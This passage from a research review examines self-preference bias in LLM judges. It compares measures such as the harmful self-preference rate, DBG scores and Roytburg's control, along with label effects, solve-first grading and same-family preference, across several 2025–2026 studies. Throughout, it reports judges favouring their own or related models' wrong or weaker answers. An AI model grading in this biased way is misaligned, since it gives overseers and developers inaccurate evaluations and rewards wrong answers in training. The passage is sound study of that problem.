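They calculate this separately for each rival and then average the seven results. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the experiment, had the following rates:

| Test | Picks its own answer, all comparisons | Is right when it picks its own | Picks its own when it is wrong and the rival is right |
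|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| MMLU | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| MBPP+ | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |

Most of the time, then, Qwen favours its own answer because it is right. But when it got a mathematics problem wrong and a rival got it right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. Stronger models were generally less likely to fail a problem that a rival solved, but more likely to favour their own answer when they did, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU. These judges gave their verdicts immediately, and letting them reason first reduced how often they favoured their own wrong answers.

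The 86% is an average that gives each of the seven rivals equal weight. Qwen chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, and about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. Some of the 100% figures probably rest on only a few cases, because a strong model seldom fails a problem that a weak one solves.

The results also differ between rival models, which raises doubt about whether self-preference is the cause. On MMLU, Qwen preferred its own wrong answer to Llama-3.2-1B's right one in every case, but to GPT-4o's right one in only 21% of cases. If Qwen simply favoured its own work, the bias should have been visible against both. The pattern would arise more naturally if Qwen couldn't tell which answer was right and chose the response that looked more competent, or if it implicitly solved the question while judging and repeated its mistake unless an explanation as good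 as GPT-4o's corrected it. The harmful rate measures how often the judge still prefers its own wrong answer after comparing the two, whatever the reason.

### Subtracting an outside verdict

Open-ended requests have no answer key. Another group, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the key with the majority vote of three outside models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They called this vote the gold judgment and defined bias as a simple difference, the DBG score:

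DBG = (win rate the judge gives its own answers) − (win rate the gold judgment gives them)

Allowing for quality can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. On AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B. That is 2.3 points above the 50.0% Llama gave Qwen's answers, which suggests slight self-preference, but 2.2 points below the 54.5% given by the gold judgment.

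To check the gold judgment, Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers. The gold judgment matched the human judgment on 74 pairs. The overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%, but that three-point gap makes a DBG score of two or three points hard to distinguish from an error in the gold judgment.

Larger differences appeared between models of different sizes. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had 2.1, so the researchers concluded that larger models are less biased. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had found that stronger models were more prone to harmful self-preference. The two results are compatible because the DBG score covers all comparisons, while the harmful self-preference rate covers only those in which the judge's own answer was worse.

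The DBG score has two weaknesses of its own. First, it can be high for a judge that has no preference for its own outputs. If a very weak model should win 8 contests in 100 but judges by tossing a coin, it awards itself about 50, which gives it a DBG score of about 42 points. Second, opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a judge should win 40 contests in 100, but it awards itself 15 of the 60 it should lose and gives its opponent 13 of the 40 it should win. It ends up with 42 wins and a DBG score of only 2 points, despite getting 28 contests wrong.

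### Another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, dealt with both weaknesses by adding a control. They took the contests that a judge should have lost, and replaced the judge's answer with a losing answer to the same question by a different model. If the judge picks the stranger's bad answer as often as its own, authorship can't be what drew it to its own. The measure is

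excess = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)

with both answers facing the same better one. Where several other models had also lost, the researchers averaged over them.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier designs with this control, including those of Panickssery and both Chen groups. Across 37,448 pairs, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared. A statistically significant excess remained in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The table gives a selection. The starting rates differ from those of Wei-Lin Chen's group partly because Roytburg's group recorded the probability the judge assigned to each option instead of counting verdicts.

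| Judge | Task | Probability of picking its own losing answer | Excess, in points | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AlpacaEval | 24.9% | +9.2 | 900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | +6.8 | 2,038 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
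| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |

The first two rows reverse the DBG ranking. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had the worst DBG score, chose at random and showed no preference for its own answers. Qwen2.5-14B, which had looked almost neutral, preferred its own inferior answers to better ones from others.

On MATH500, the excess fell to zero or below for seven of the eleven judges. On MMLU, it remained significant for seven, including all five Qwen models, and was greater in the larger Qwen models. Qwen2.5-72B had a significant excess on all three tests that a program can mark, though its MATH500 figure comes from just 20 problems. The result depended heavily on the task for Llama-3.3-70B, which had one of the largest excesses on MMLU and none on MATH500.

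The GPT-4 row is not enough to overturn Panickssery's result, even though GPT-4 favoured other models' losing summaries over its own. The control requires only that both summaries lost to the same rival, so a narrow loss counts the same as a heavy one. The stand-ins for GPT-4 were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer models that may have written better summaries. Roytburg and colleagues checked that judges and their stand-ins won about equally often overall, and found a correlation of 0.85 between the two win rates. This makes a serious mismatch less likely in general but doesn't rule it out for a particular judge or summary.

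### The mistakes a judge shares

The control removes the effect of anything that would make the judge accept a bad answer from any source, such as a hard question, poor judgment or a preference for confident prose. It can also remove something important for training.

The triangle in the MT-Bench example has an area of 3. A judge that always calculates the area as 0 would pick its own "0" over a correct "3" every time, but it would pick another model's "0" just as often. The excess is 100% minus 100%, or zero, so the judge appears unbiased towards itself. The control therefore misses this kind of answer agreement, although a reward model that made the same error would still reward the wrong answer.

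The control can also overstate self-preference. If the stranger's wrong answer is 6, a judge whose own answer is 0 has no reason to prefer the 6 to the 3. It always picks its own "0" and picks the stranger's "6" perhaps half the time. The resulting excess of 50 points looks like self-preference, although the judge chooses only by the number.

As a check, Roytburg and colleagues kept only those stand-ins whose final answer was the same wrong answer as the judge's, so the two responses differed only in working and wording. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, three of the eleven judges still had an excess: 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. For the other eight, the excess was zero or negative. The three judges seem to have favoured something in their own text other than its final answer.

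The same check gives rough evidence on whether judges especially favour answers that share their mistake. If they did, the excess should have shrunk once every stand-in shared the mistake. It fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, and the average over all eleven judges was about zero in both comparisons. That counts slightly against a strong general preference for shared mistakes. But the two comparisons may cover different questions, and the averages don't fully match the main results, where Gemma-2-27B has a positive excess on all three tests rather than the negative average it has in this check. The judges in this check also gave immediate verdicts with no solution of their own in the prompt, unlike a solve-first judge, which has its own conclusion in context when it grades.

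### Pairs of near-equal quality

The Roytburg control covers only comparisons that a judge's own answer should lose. Bias may matter more when two answers are about equally good, because it has no clear difference in quality to overcome. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied such pairs in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

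Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers measured how often a model picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it picked a designated answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest bias towards its own answers, at +0.307. It picked them in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at −0.229, picking them in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +0.226 and the older DeepSeek-R1 scored −0.097, so the direction can differ even between models from one developer.

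As Yang and colleagues define it, the baseline can't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although they intended it to. Every pair of other models' answers counts twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so any preference between them cancels out. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent. Claude's baseline of 42.2% means that it stuck to its choice in about 84% of pairs, whatever it liked about the answers. A judge that likes long answers would therefore seem biased in its own favour if it writes long ones and against itself if it writes short ones.

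The paired answers may also differ in quality. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the largest difference at which two answers counted as equal. As a check, three human experts grouped answers by quality, and they agreed with the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs chosen to be difficult. The effects for LongCat and Claude have opposite signs and are too large to attribute to chance, but they may reflect the qualities each model scores highly in any answer as much as self-preference.

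### Telling the judge whose work it is

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used story plans instead of written stories, so the judges had no prose to recognise. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, covering events, characters, settings and styles, and had each model choose 20 that would make a good story. Each model did this 30 times. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

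The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing their source. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the widest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. When they included all ten judges and let the level of bias differ between them, the average again did not differ significantly from zero. The judges' individual biases varied a lot, by around half a point, which fits the mixture of positive and negative biases that Yang and colleagues found.

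The researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, and presented each one both as "your own selection" and as the work of another language model. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, while who had actually made the selection had no detectable effect. All ten judges favoured work labelled as their own. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work with that label, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's, and six models did both.

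Chae and colleagues repeated the label test on 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by slightly more, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Panickssery and colleagues had found some evidence of a label effect in 2024. On one of their two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their own label.

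So a grading prompt that tells the judge which work is its own can create a bias that blind grading would not. The blind test found no bias, but that result is harder to generalise because a list of story ingredients has none of the wording, layout or reasoning that might lead a model to favour its own full answer.

### Models from 2026

Most of the judges in the experiments on checkable answers date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest from the first half of 2025. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) adds a newer result. It tests how well judges grade AI agents' use of software tools, with a program supplying the true accuracy. GPT-5.4 did not overrate its own work overall, but on one measure, sequence accuracy, it overrated its own work by 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.008 for any other model.

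The evidence of self-preference is much stronger for open-ended medical answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. The same models then ranked the anonymous answers to each question from first to eighth. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. These ranks are all for the same answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because its answer is good.

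All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The table's first two columns of figures are calculated from the published difference and the share of rivals that each judge ranked below itself.

| Judge | Average place it gave its own answer | Average place from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
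| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5's self-preference looks moderate on this measure, but the other judges already rank its answers second on average, so it could gain at most one place, and it gained nearly that much. The Qwen models rank their own answers near the bottom, but still slightly higher than other judges do. By a simple count of wins, Opus would have looked like the most biased judge, and the Qwen models' bias would have gone undetected.

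The gap persisted when the procedure was changed in several ways. Without scoring criteria it was 1.26 places, and on simulated conversations with patients it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62. When Ansari and colleagues labelled each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, the gap narrowed slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. The judges may not have known which name was their own, since a prompt can include the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" without identifying the judge as that model. This could explain the apparent contradiction with the label study.

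A judge can score its own answers higher than a panel does without favouring them because they are its own. Sol may value things in a medical answer that the other judges overlook, and may write its answers accordingly. The researchers' physician review is incomplete, so it is not yet known whether Sol overrates its answers or the panel underrates them. Judges can also disagree widely about work that none of them wrote. In the 2026 study *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, GPT-OSS-120b scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other three judges' consensus. On summaries by an unrelated model, Qwen3-235B, it scored 10 to 15 points below the consensus, while GPT-4o-mini scored 13 to 16 points above it. When judges disagree this much, a judge's score for its own work can look unusual for reasons unrelated to authorship. In the medical study,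 though, all eight gaps favour the judge, which would be unlikely if they came from unrelated differences in taste.

Human ratings offer a firmer measure of quality. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related model, the judge favoured answers from its own model or model family more than both the human annotators and unrelated judges did. The effect was clearest in ratings of overall quality and of how natural an answer sounded.

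## Does writing its own answer first make a judge favour itself more?

Writing its own answer first probably makes a judge favour itself more, at least on questions it gets wrong, but the evidence is thin. In the most direct experiment, judges favoured their own responses more when the grading prompt contained their own answer than when it contained no reference. The experiment can't show whether this was caused by authorship or only by agreement between the response and the reference. Asking a judge to reason before its verdict is a different procedure, and its effect on self-preference varies between models and tasks.

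### The same responses, graded with different references

Krumdick and colleagues, who corrected the triangle answer in MT-Bench, wanted questions that read like ordinary requests but have definite answers. Analysts at a financial services company wrote 80 two-part conversations on business and finance, with a reference answer for each of the 160 questions. Each question took about an hour to write and check. In one, a firm leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, so the nine months to December cost $7,875. The firm has already paid $3,000, so it records the remaining $4,875 as a cost it has not yet paid.

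The researchers added MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions to these. They rewrote 15 of the original reference answers because those answers were either wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning.

Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses, marking a response incorrect if any part of it was wrong. The researchers set aside the 14% that had no clear majority label. Five of the six models then served as judges. In single grading, the judge marked one response as correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it chose between two responses, exactly one of which was correct. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the judge's choice changed.

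The judges graded with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer as the reference. They also graded with two deliberately bad references: a human-written answer edited to be wrong, and an answer to a different question.

Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement between judges and human labels with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

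κ = 1 − (1 − pₒ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judge and humans agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.3 means they agree on 65% of cases, and a kappa of 0.8 means they agree on 90%.

The April 2026 revision of the paper gives these kappas for GPT-4o:

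| Task | GPT-4o's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Correct | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Pairwise | Wrong | 0.30 ± 0.09 | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.06 |
| Single | Correct | 0.46 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.06 | 0.59 ± 0.06 |
| Single | Wrong | 0.16 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.81 ± 0.13 |

When GPT-4o had answered a question correctly, seeing that answer helped it pick the right response from a pair. When it had answered wrongly, seeing its answer lowered its agreement with the human labels from 0.30 to 0.16. A human reference raised agreement to 0.83 on the same questions, so GPT-4o could grade them once it had the right answer.

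The fall from 0.30 to 0.16 could still be due to chance. GPT-4o failed about 60 of the 200 questions at most, and the two intervals overlap. They are 0.21 to 0.39 without a reference and 0.08 to 0.24 with its own answer as the reference. Single grading shows no such drop, but agreement was already so low that it could not have fallen much. When the researchers repeated single grading with a reworded prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.10 in both conditions.

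The next table gives the kappas for all five judges on the questions each had answered wrongly. The margins of error range from 0.05 to 0.14.

| Judge | Pairwise, no reference | Pairwise, own answer | Single, no reference | Single, own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Phi-4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
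| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

In pairwise grading, four judges did worse when they could see their own wrong answer, and Phi-4 did no better. In single grading, Llama and Qwen improved. The pairwise results also depend on the measure, since Qwen and Yi improved slightly by F1 score. Using the judge's own wrong answer as a reference clearly failed to help, but the evidence that it did harm comes mostly from GPT-4o's pairwise result.

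Across all questions, pairwise F1 rose for every judge that used its own answer. GPT-4o's rose from 0.82 to 0.86 because it had answered about 70% of the questions correctly and gained more on those than it lost on the rest. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss that the judge got worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly.

None of these kappas measures self-preference, because each combines pairs that include the judge's own response with pairs of responses by other models.

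### Own responses and everyone else's

To look for self-preference itself, Krumdick and colleagues went back to single grading and measured two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the judge marks correct, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it marks incorrect. A judge that favours itself should have a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate on its own responses than on other models' responses.

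On average, the judges accepted their own incorrect responses more often than other models' incorrect responses, whichever reference they had. The gap was particularly large when they used their own answer as the reference or had no reference. A human reference reduced both kinds of error and narrowed the gap. With the edited, wrong references, judges accepted few incorrect responses but rejected many correct ones. An answer to an unrelated question did not have that effect, so a slightly wrong reference can be worse than an irrelevant one.

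Krumdick and colleagues conclude that giving a model its own answer as a reference worsens self-preference compared with giving it no reference. In the text, they give the direction of the difference but not its size. This finding comes closest to answering this section's question directly, but it has a serious weakness.

A judge can accept more of its own incorrect responses than another model's without favouring itself. Its own all come from questions it failed, while some of the other model's come from questions the judge can answer, where it finds mistakes much more easily. Suppose a judge and a rival each get 30 questions wrong out of 100, including 10 that both get wrong. The judge accepts 60% of incorrect responses on questions it failed and 10% on questions it solved, whoever wrote them. It therefore accepts 18 of its own 30 incorrect responses, but only 8 of the rival's 30 (6 of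 the 10 on shared failures and 2 of the other 20). Its false positive rate is 60% for its own responses and 27% for the rival's.

The same thing happens with false negatives. A judge's own correct responses all come from questions it solved, but some of the rival's come from questions the judge failed, where it is more likely to reject a correct response. A judge with no self-preference can therefore show both signs of it. Roytburg and colleagues' control removes this difference in difficulty by comparing losing answers to the same question. Krumdick and colleagues had no such control.

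The imaginary judge can also be given its own answers as references. In the real experiment, the reference seems to have been the same response that the model had given as a candidate. A judge grading itself would then have compared a text with an identical copy, using a prompt that included the sentence "The reference answer is always correct." So the imaginary judge should accept nearly all of its own 30 incorrect responses. Of the rival's 10 incorrect responses on shared failures, it should accept mainly those that make the same mistake. The gap widens even though authorship still plays no part in the judge's decisions.

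So the finding fits a preference for answers that agree with the judge's own at least as well as it fits self-preference in the strict sense. The rival model's correct answers lose marks either way, so the distinction makes little difference to its ranking.

The prompt also didn't identify the reference as the judge's own work. Chae and colleagues found that an "own" label raises scores, but that effect could not occur here. It could occur in a judge that writes its solution and its verdict in one continuous output, as RM-R1 does, because its answer is plainly part of its own reply.

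### Whether authorship of the reference matters

A judge might do badly with its own reference because it wrote the reference or because the reference is wrong. To separate these explanations, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that the human labellers said GPT-4o had answered correctly, and gave its answers to all five judges as references. The table compares these references with the others on the same questions, with margins of error from 0.06 to 0.10.

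| Reference | All these questions | Judge's own answer correct | Judge's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's, verified | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| From another question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Human-written, edited to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

(A kappa for all the questions can exceed the kappas for both groups, because it also credits a judge for accepting more responses to easy questions, where more of them are correct.)

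GPT-4o's verified answers worked nearly as well as the human ones. On questions that a judge had failed, they raised its kappa from 0.22 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 for a human reference. The edited references kept the human style but lost most of the benefit. A reference evidently helps by supplying the right answer, and it matters little whether a person or a model wrote it. With human references, even a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, reached a kappa of 0.63 in single grading, well above GPT-4o's 0.47 without any.

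The human references' remaining lead may come partly from how the labellers worked. They had the human answer in front of them and were told to grade as if it were correct. One finance question, for example, asks for a loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan amount divided by the value of what secures it. The human answer first reduces the value of the securities by the $20.35 million that the seller must retain, and gets 34.5%. Without that subtraction, the ratio is 33.3%. A judge without the human reference has to guess which method the labellers expected.

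The comparison supports checking a judge's answer before using it, but leaves partly open whether it matters who wrote that answer. Of the five judges, only GPT-4o graded against its own verified answers, while the other four used another model's. Because the table pools all five, it can't show whether GPT-4o was more lenient towards its own responses when its own correct answer was the standard. Krumdick and colleagues warn that verified model-written references might improve accuracy while increasing bias, and they leave that to later work.

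### Reasoning before the verdict

Solve-first grading makes a judge write more before it decides, and there is some evidence that extra thinking reduces self-preference.

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this on the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. They compared three levels of reasoning. At the first, the judge gave its verdict immediately. At the second, the same model wrote out its reasoning step by step before the verdict. At the third, they replaced the judge with a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, that its developer had distilled into a Llama or Qwen model of matching size. (Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.)

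On mathematics and general knowledge, every judge favoured its own wrong answer most often when it gave an immediate verdict, less often when it reasoned, and least often at the third level. The proportional drop was larger in mathematics and programming than in general knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because mathematics and programming depend more on reasoning.

The step from the first level to the second is the cleaner comparison because the model stays the same. At the third level the judges were different models with different training, so their lower rates may reflect better mathematical ability as well as longer reasoning. The rate counts only outright choices of the judge's own answer, and a verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as a tie. The rate can therefore fall because the judge chose the correct rival more often or because more of its verdicts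 were ties.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and applied their control. The table shows the excess in favour of the judge's own losing answers, in percentage points.

| Judge | Mathematics, immediate | Mathematics, reasoned | General knowledge, immediate | General knowledge, reasoned | Programming, immediate | Programming, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
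| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | −7.3 | +0.3 | −12.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | +4.4 | +23.3 | +9.7 | +9.0 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.4 | +18.9 | +10.3 | −4.8 | +6.6 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | +18.4 | +12.9 | +10.3 | +6.9 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +12.4 | +8.3 | +17.1 | +10.3 | +0.5 | +2.3 |

In mathematics, reasoning doubled the excess for Qwen2.5-7B and changed it from slightly negative to large and positive for Qwen2.5-14B, but lowered it for Qwen2.5-32B. Reasoning lowered the excess for all five judges in general knowledge and for four of the five in programming.

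Roytburg and colleagues call the effect of reasoning inconsistent, and say that self-preference seems to rise for Qwen models and on the general-knowledge test. The rise on the general-knowledge test appears only in the rates before the control. Four of the five judges picked their own losing answers on that test more often when they reasoned, but the rate at which they picked other models' losing answers rose even more. Reasoning seems to have made these judges more willing to accept bad answers in general, while the advantage of their own answers over other models' shrank.

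The comparison is less reliable than it looks in the table. The reasoned results cover far more cases than the immediate ones (for example, 785 against 70 for Qwen2.5-14B in general knowledge), so part of any change may come from the difference in cases. In mathematics, the immediate figures for the three Qwen models are based on 24 to 29 cases each, so the apparent jump for Qwen2.5-14B starts from a very uncertain figure.

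Even without the control, the results do not show the consistent decline that Chen and colleagues reported. Judges picked their own losing answers more often in 8 of the 15 combinations of judge and test. The two groups scored verdicts differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Reasoning before the verdict can reduce self-preference, but a developer can't assume it will for a given model and task.

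### Why reasoning is different from committing to an answer

In both experiments, the judge read the two candidate answers before it wrote anything. The prompts asked for a verdict at the end but did not tell the judge to solve the question itself. The judge could therefore use its reasoning to check a step in an answer, notice where the two answers diverged, and work out which was right at that point.

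A judge that writes its answer in a separate run has none of this information. It has to choose a method and reach a conclusion on its own, and then it grades with that conclusion in the prompt. Language models produce each word based on all the text before it, so the judge's own answer can influence every later step of the assessment.

The telephone lease shows how the two procedures could lead to different verdicts. Suppose a judge tends to overlook the $3,000 the firm has already paid, and so would calculate the unpaid cost as $7,875. One candidate answers $7,875 and another $4,875. A judge that reads both before reasoning can see that they agree until the last step, where the second subtracts a payment the first ignores. This may be enough for the judge to avoid the error. A judge that has already written $7,875, and is then given that figure as the standard, finds that one answer matches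 and the other doesn't. It can still notice the missing payment, but it has to reject its own reference to accept $4,875.

Writing its own answer first helps the judge in the opposite case, where it would have reached $4,875 by itself. If it read the candidates first, a confident explanation of $7,875 could mislead it, as happened to GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' test. When the judge writes its answer without seeing the candidates, their errors can't influence that answer, but the judge also can't use them to correct its own mistakes.

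A judge sometimes overrules its reference. Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o a reference edited to swap the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, and instructed it to trust that reference. GPT-4o pointed out the error and marked the correct response as correct. The researchers saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o. Like other planted errors, this one may have been easier to notice than a mistake of the judge's own.

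The two procedures can overlap. A judge that is free to reason may solve the question first, as Meta's J1 judges learned to do. Zheng and colleagues also tried a mixed form, in which the judge answers independently but already has the candidates in its prompt. How firmly a solve-first judge commits to its own answer therefore depends on when it sees the candidates and whether the prompt allows it to revise that answer.

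In the Krumdick experiment, judges could reason before the verdict in every condition, including the one without a reference. Comparing that condition with the one where judges used their own answer therefore roughly compares reasoning alone with reasoning after committing to an answer. Committing first improved pairwise grading for all five judges on questions they had solved, but on questions they had failed, reasoning did not overcome the effect of their own wrong answer.

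The comparison is only rough because the prompt changed along with the reference. Without a reference, the judge only had to identify mistakes in the response, whereas with one it first had to compare the response with an answer that the prompt described as always correct. Some of the effect may come from that description. A judge in the no-reference condition may also have solved the question during its reasoning, which would make the two conditions more similar than they appear.

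None of these experiments isolates the effect of answering first on how a judge grades its own responses. Zheng et al. and Lin et al. changed how the judge produced or used its own answer, but their judges graded other models' work, so the experiments could not measure self-preference.

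## Do AI judges also reward answers that share their style and opinions?

AI judges favour answers that resemble what they would write themselves, even when another model wrote them. In the best-controlled experiment, answers got about 7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same model family as the writer than from other judges. The evidence on opinions is weaker. Reward models have measurable leanings in values and politics, but it is unclear whether a judge scores an argument higher because the judge agrees with its conclusion.

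### Predictable text

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities also measure how predictable the model finds a text that someone else wrote. The usual summary is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(token, given everything before it)]

Perplexity is 2 if a model gives each token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives each a probability of one quarter. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, because it picked likely tokens when it wrote the text.

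Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked whether this explains self-preference. They compared judges' choices with human votes on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This 52-point gap was the largest among eight judges. Some of the gap may come from the data. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, and many of the other 278 may have been close calls, on which a fair judge could easily disagree with one person's vote.

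The researchers then grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies. Four of the six small open models favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did, and so did the newer Llama models added later. At a given difference in perplexity, those four judges chose their own replies about as often as they chose other models' replies. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. But they could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so this test left out the judge with the largest measured bias.

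Later work has confirmed that judges favour predictable text, but it has not confirmed that predictability explains the whole preference.

### Answers from the judge's relatives

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge compared every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the experiment measures preference for answers from other models in the judge's family, not self-preference.

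The researchers scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and counted a pair as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. A judge's support for a family is the family's average score from that judge.

To test for bias, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. They asked whether Qwen's answers got more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have confused bias with quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four.

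| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference, in points | Difference by the obvious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

(The last column follows from the first column of figures, because each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2.)

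Qwen and Yi have the same bias when the answers are held fixed, although the obvious method makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair. The average bias across the four families is 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

The effect did not shrink when the researchers used human verdicts to control for answer quality, though their two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the answers. Across 72 ways of running the analysis, the effect kept the same direction, but its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Judges also reversed their choice on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Counting these pairs as ties removes the bias towards one position but hides any preference for the judge's own model family on those pairs.

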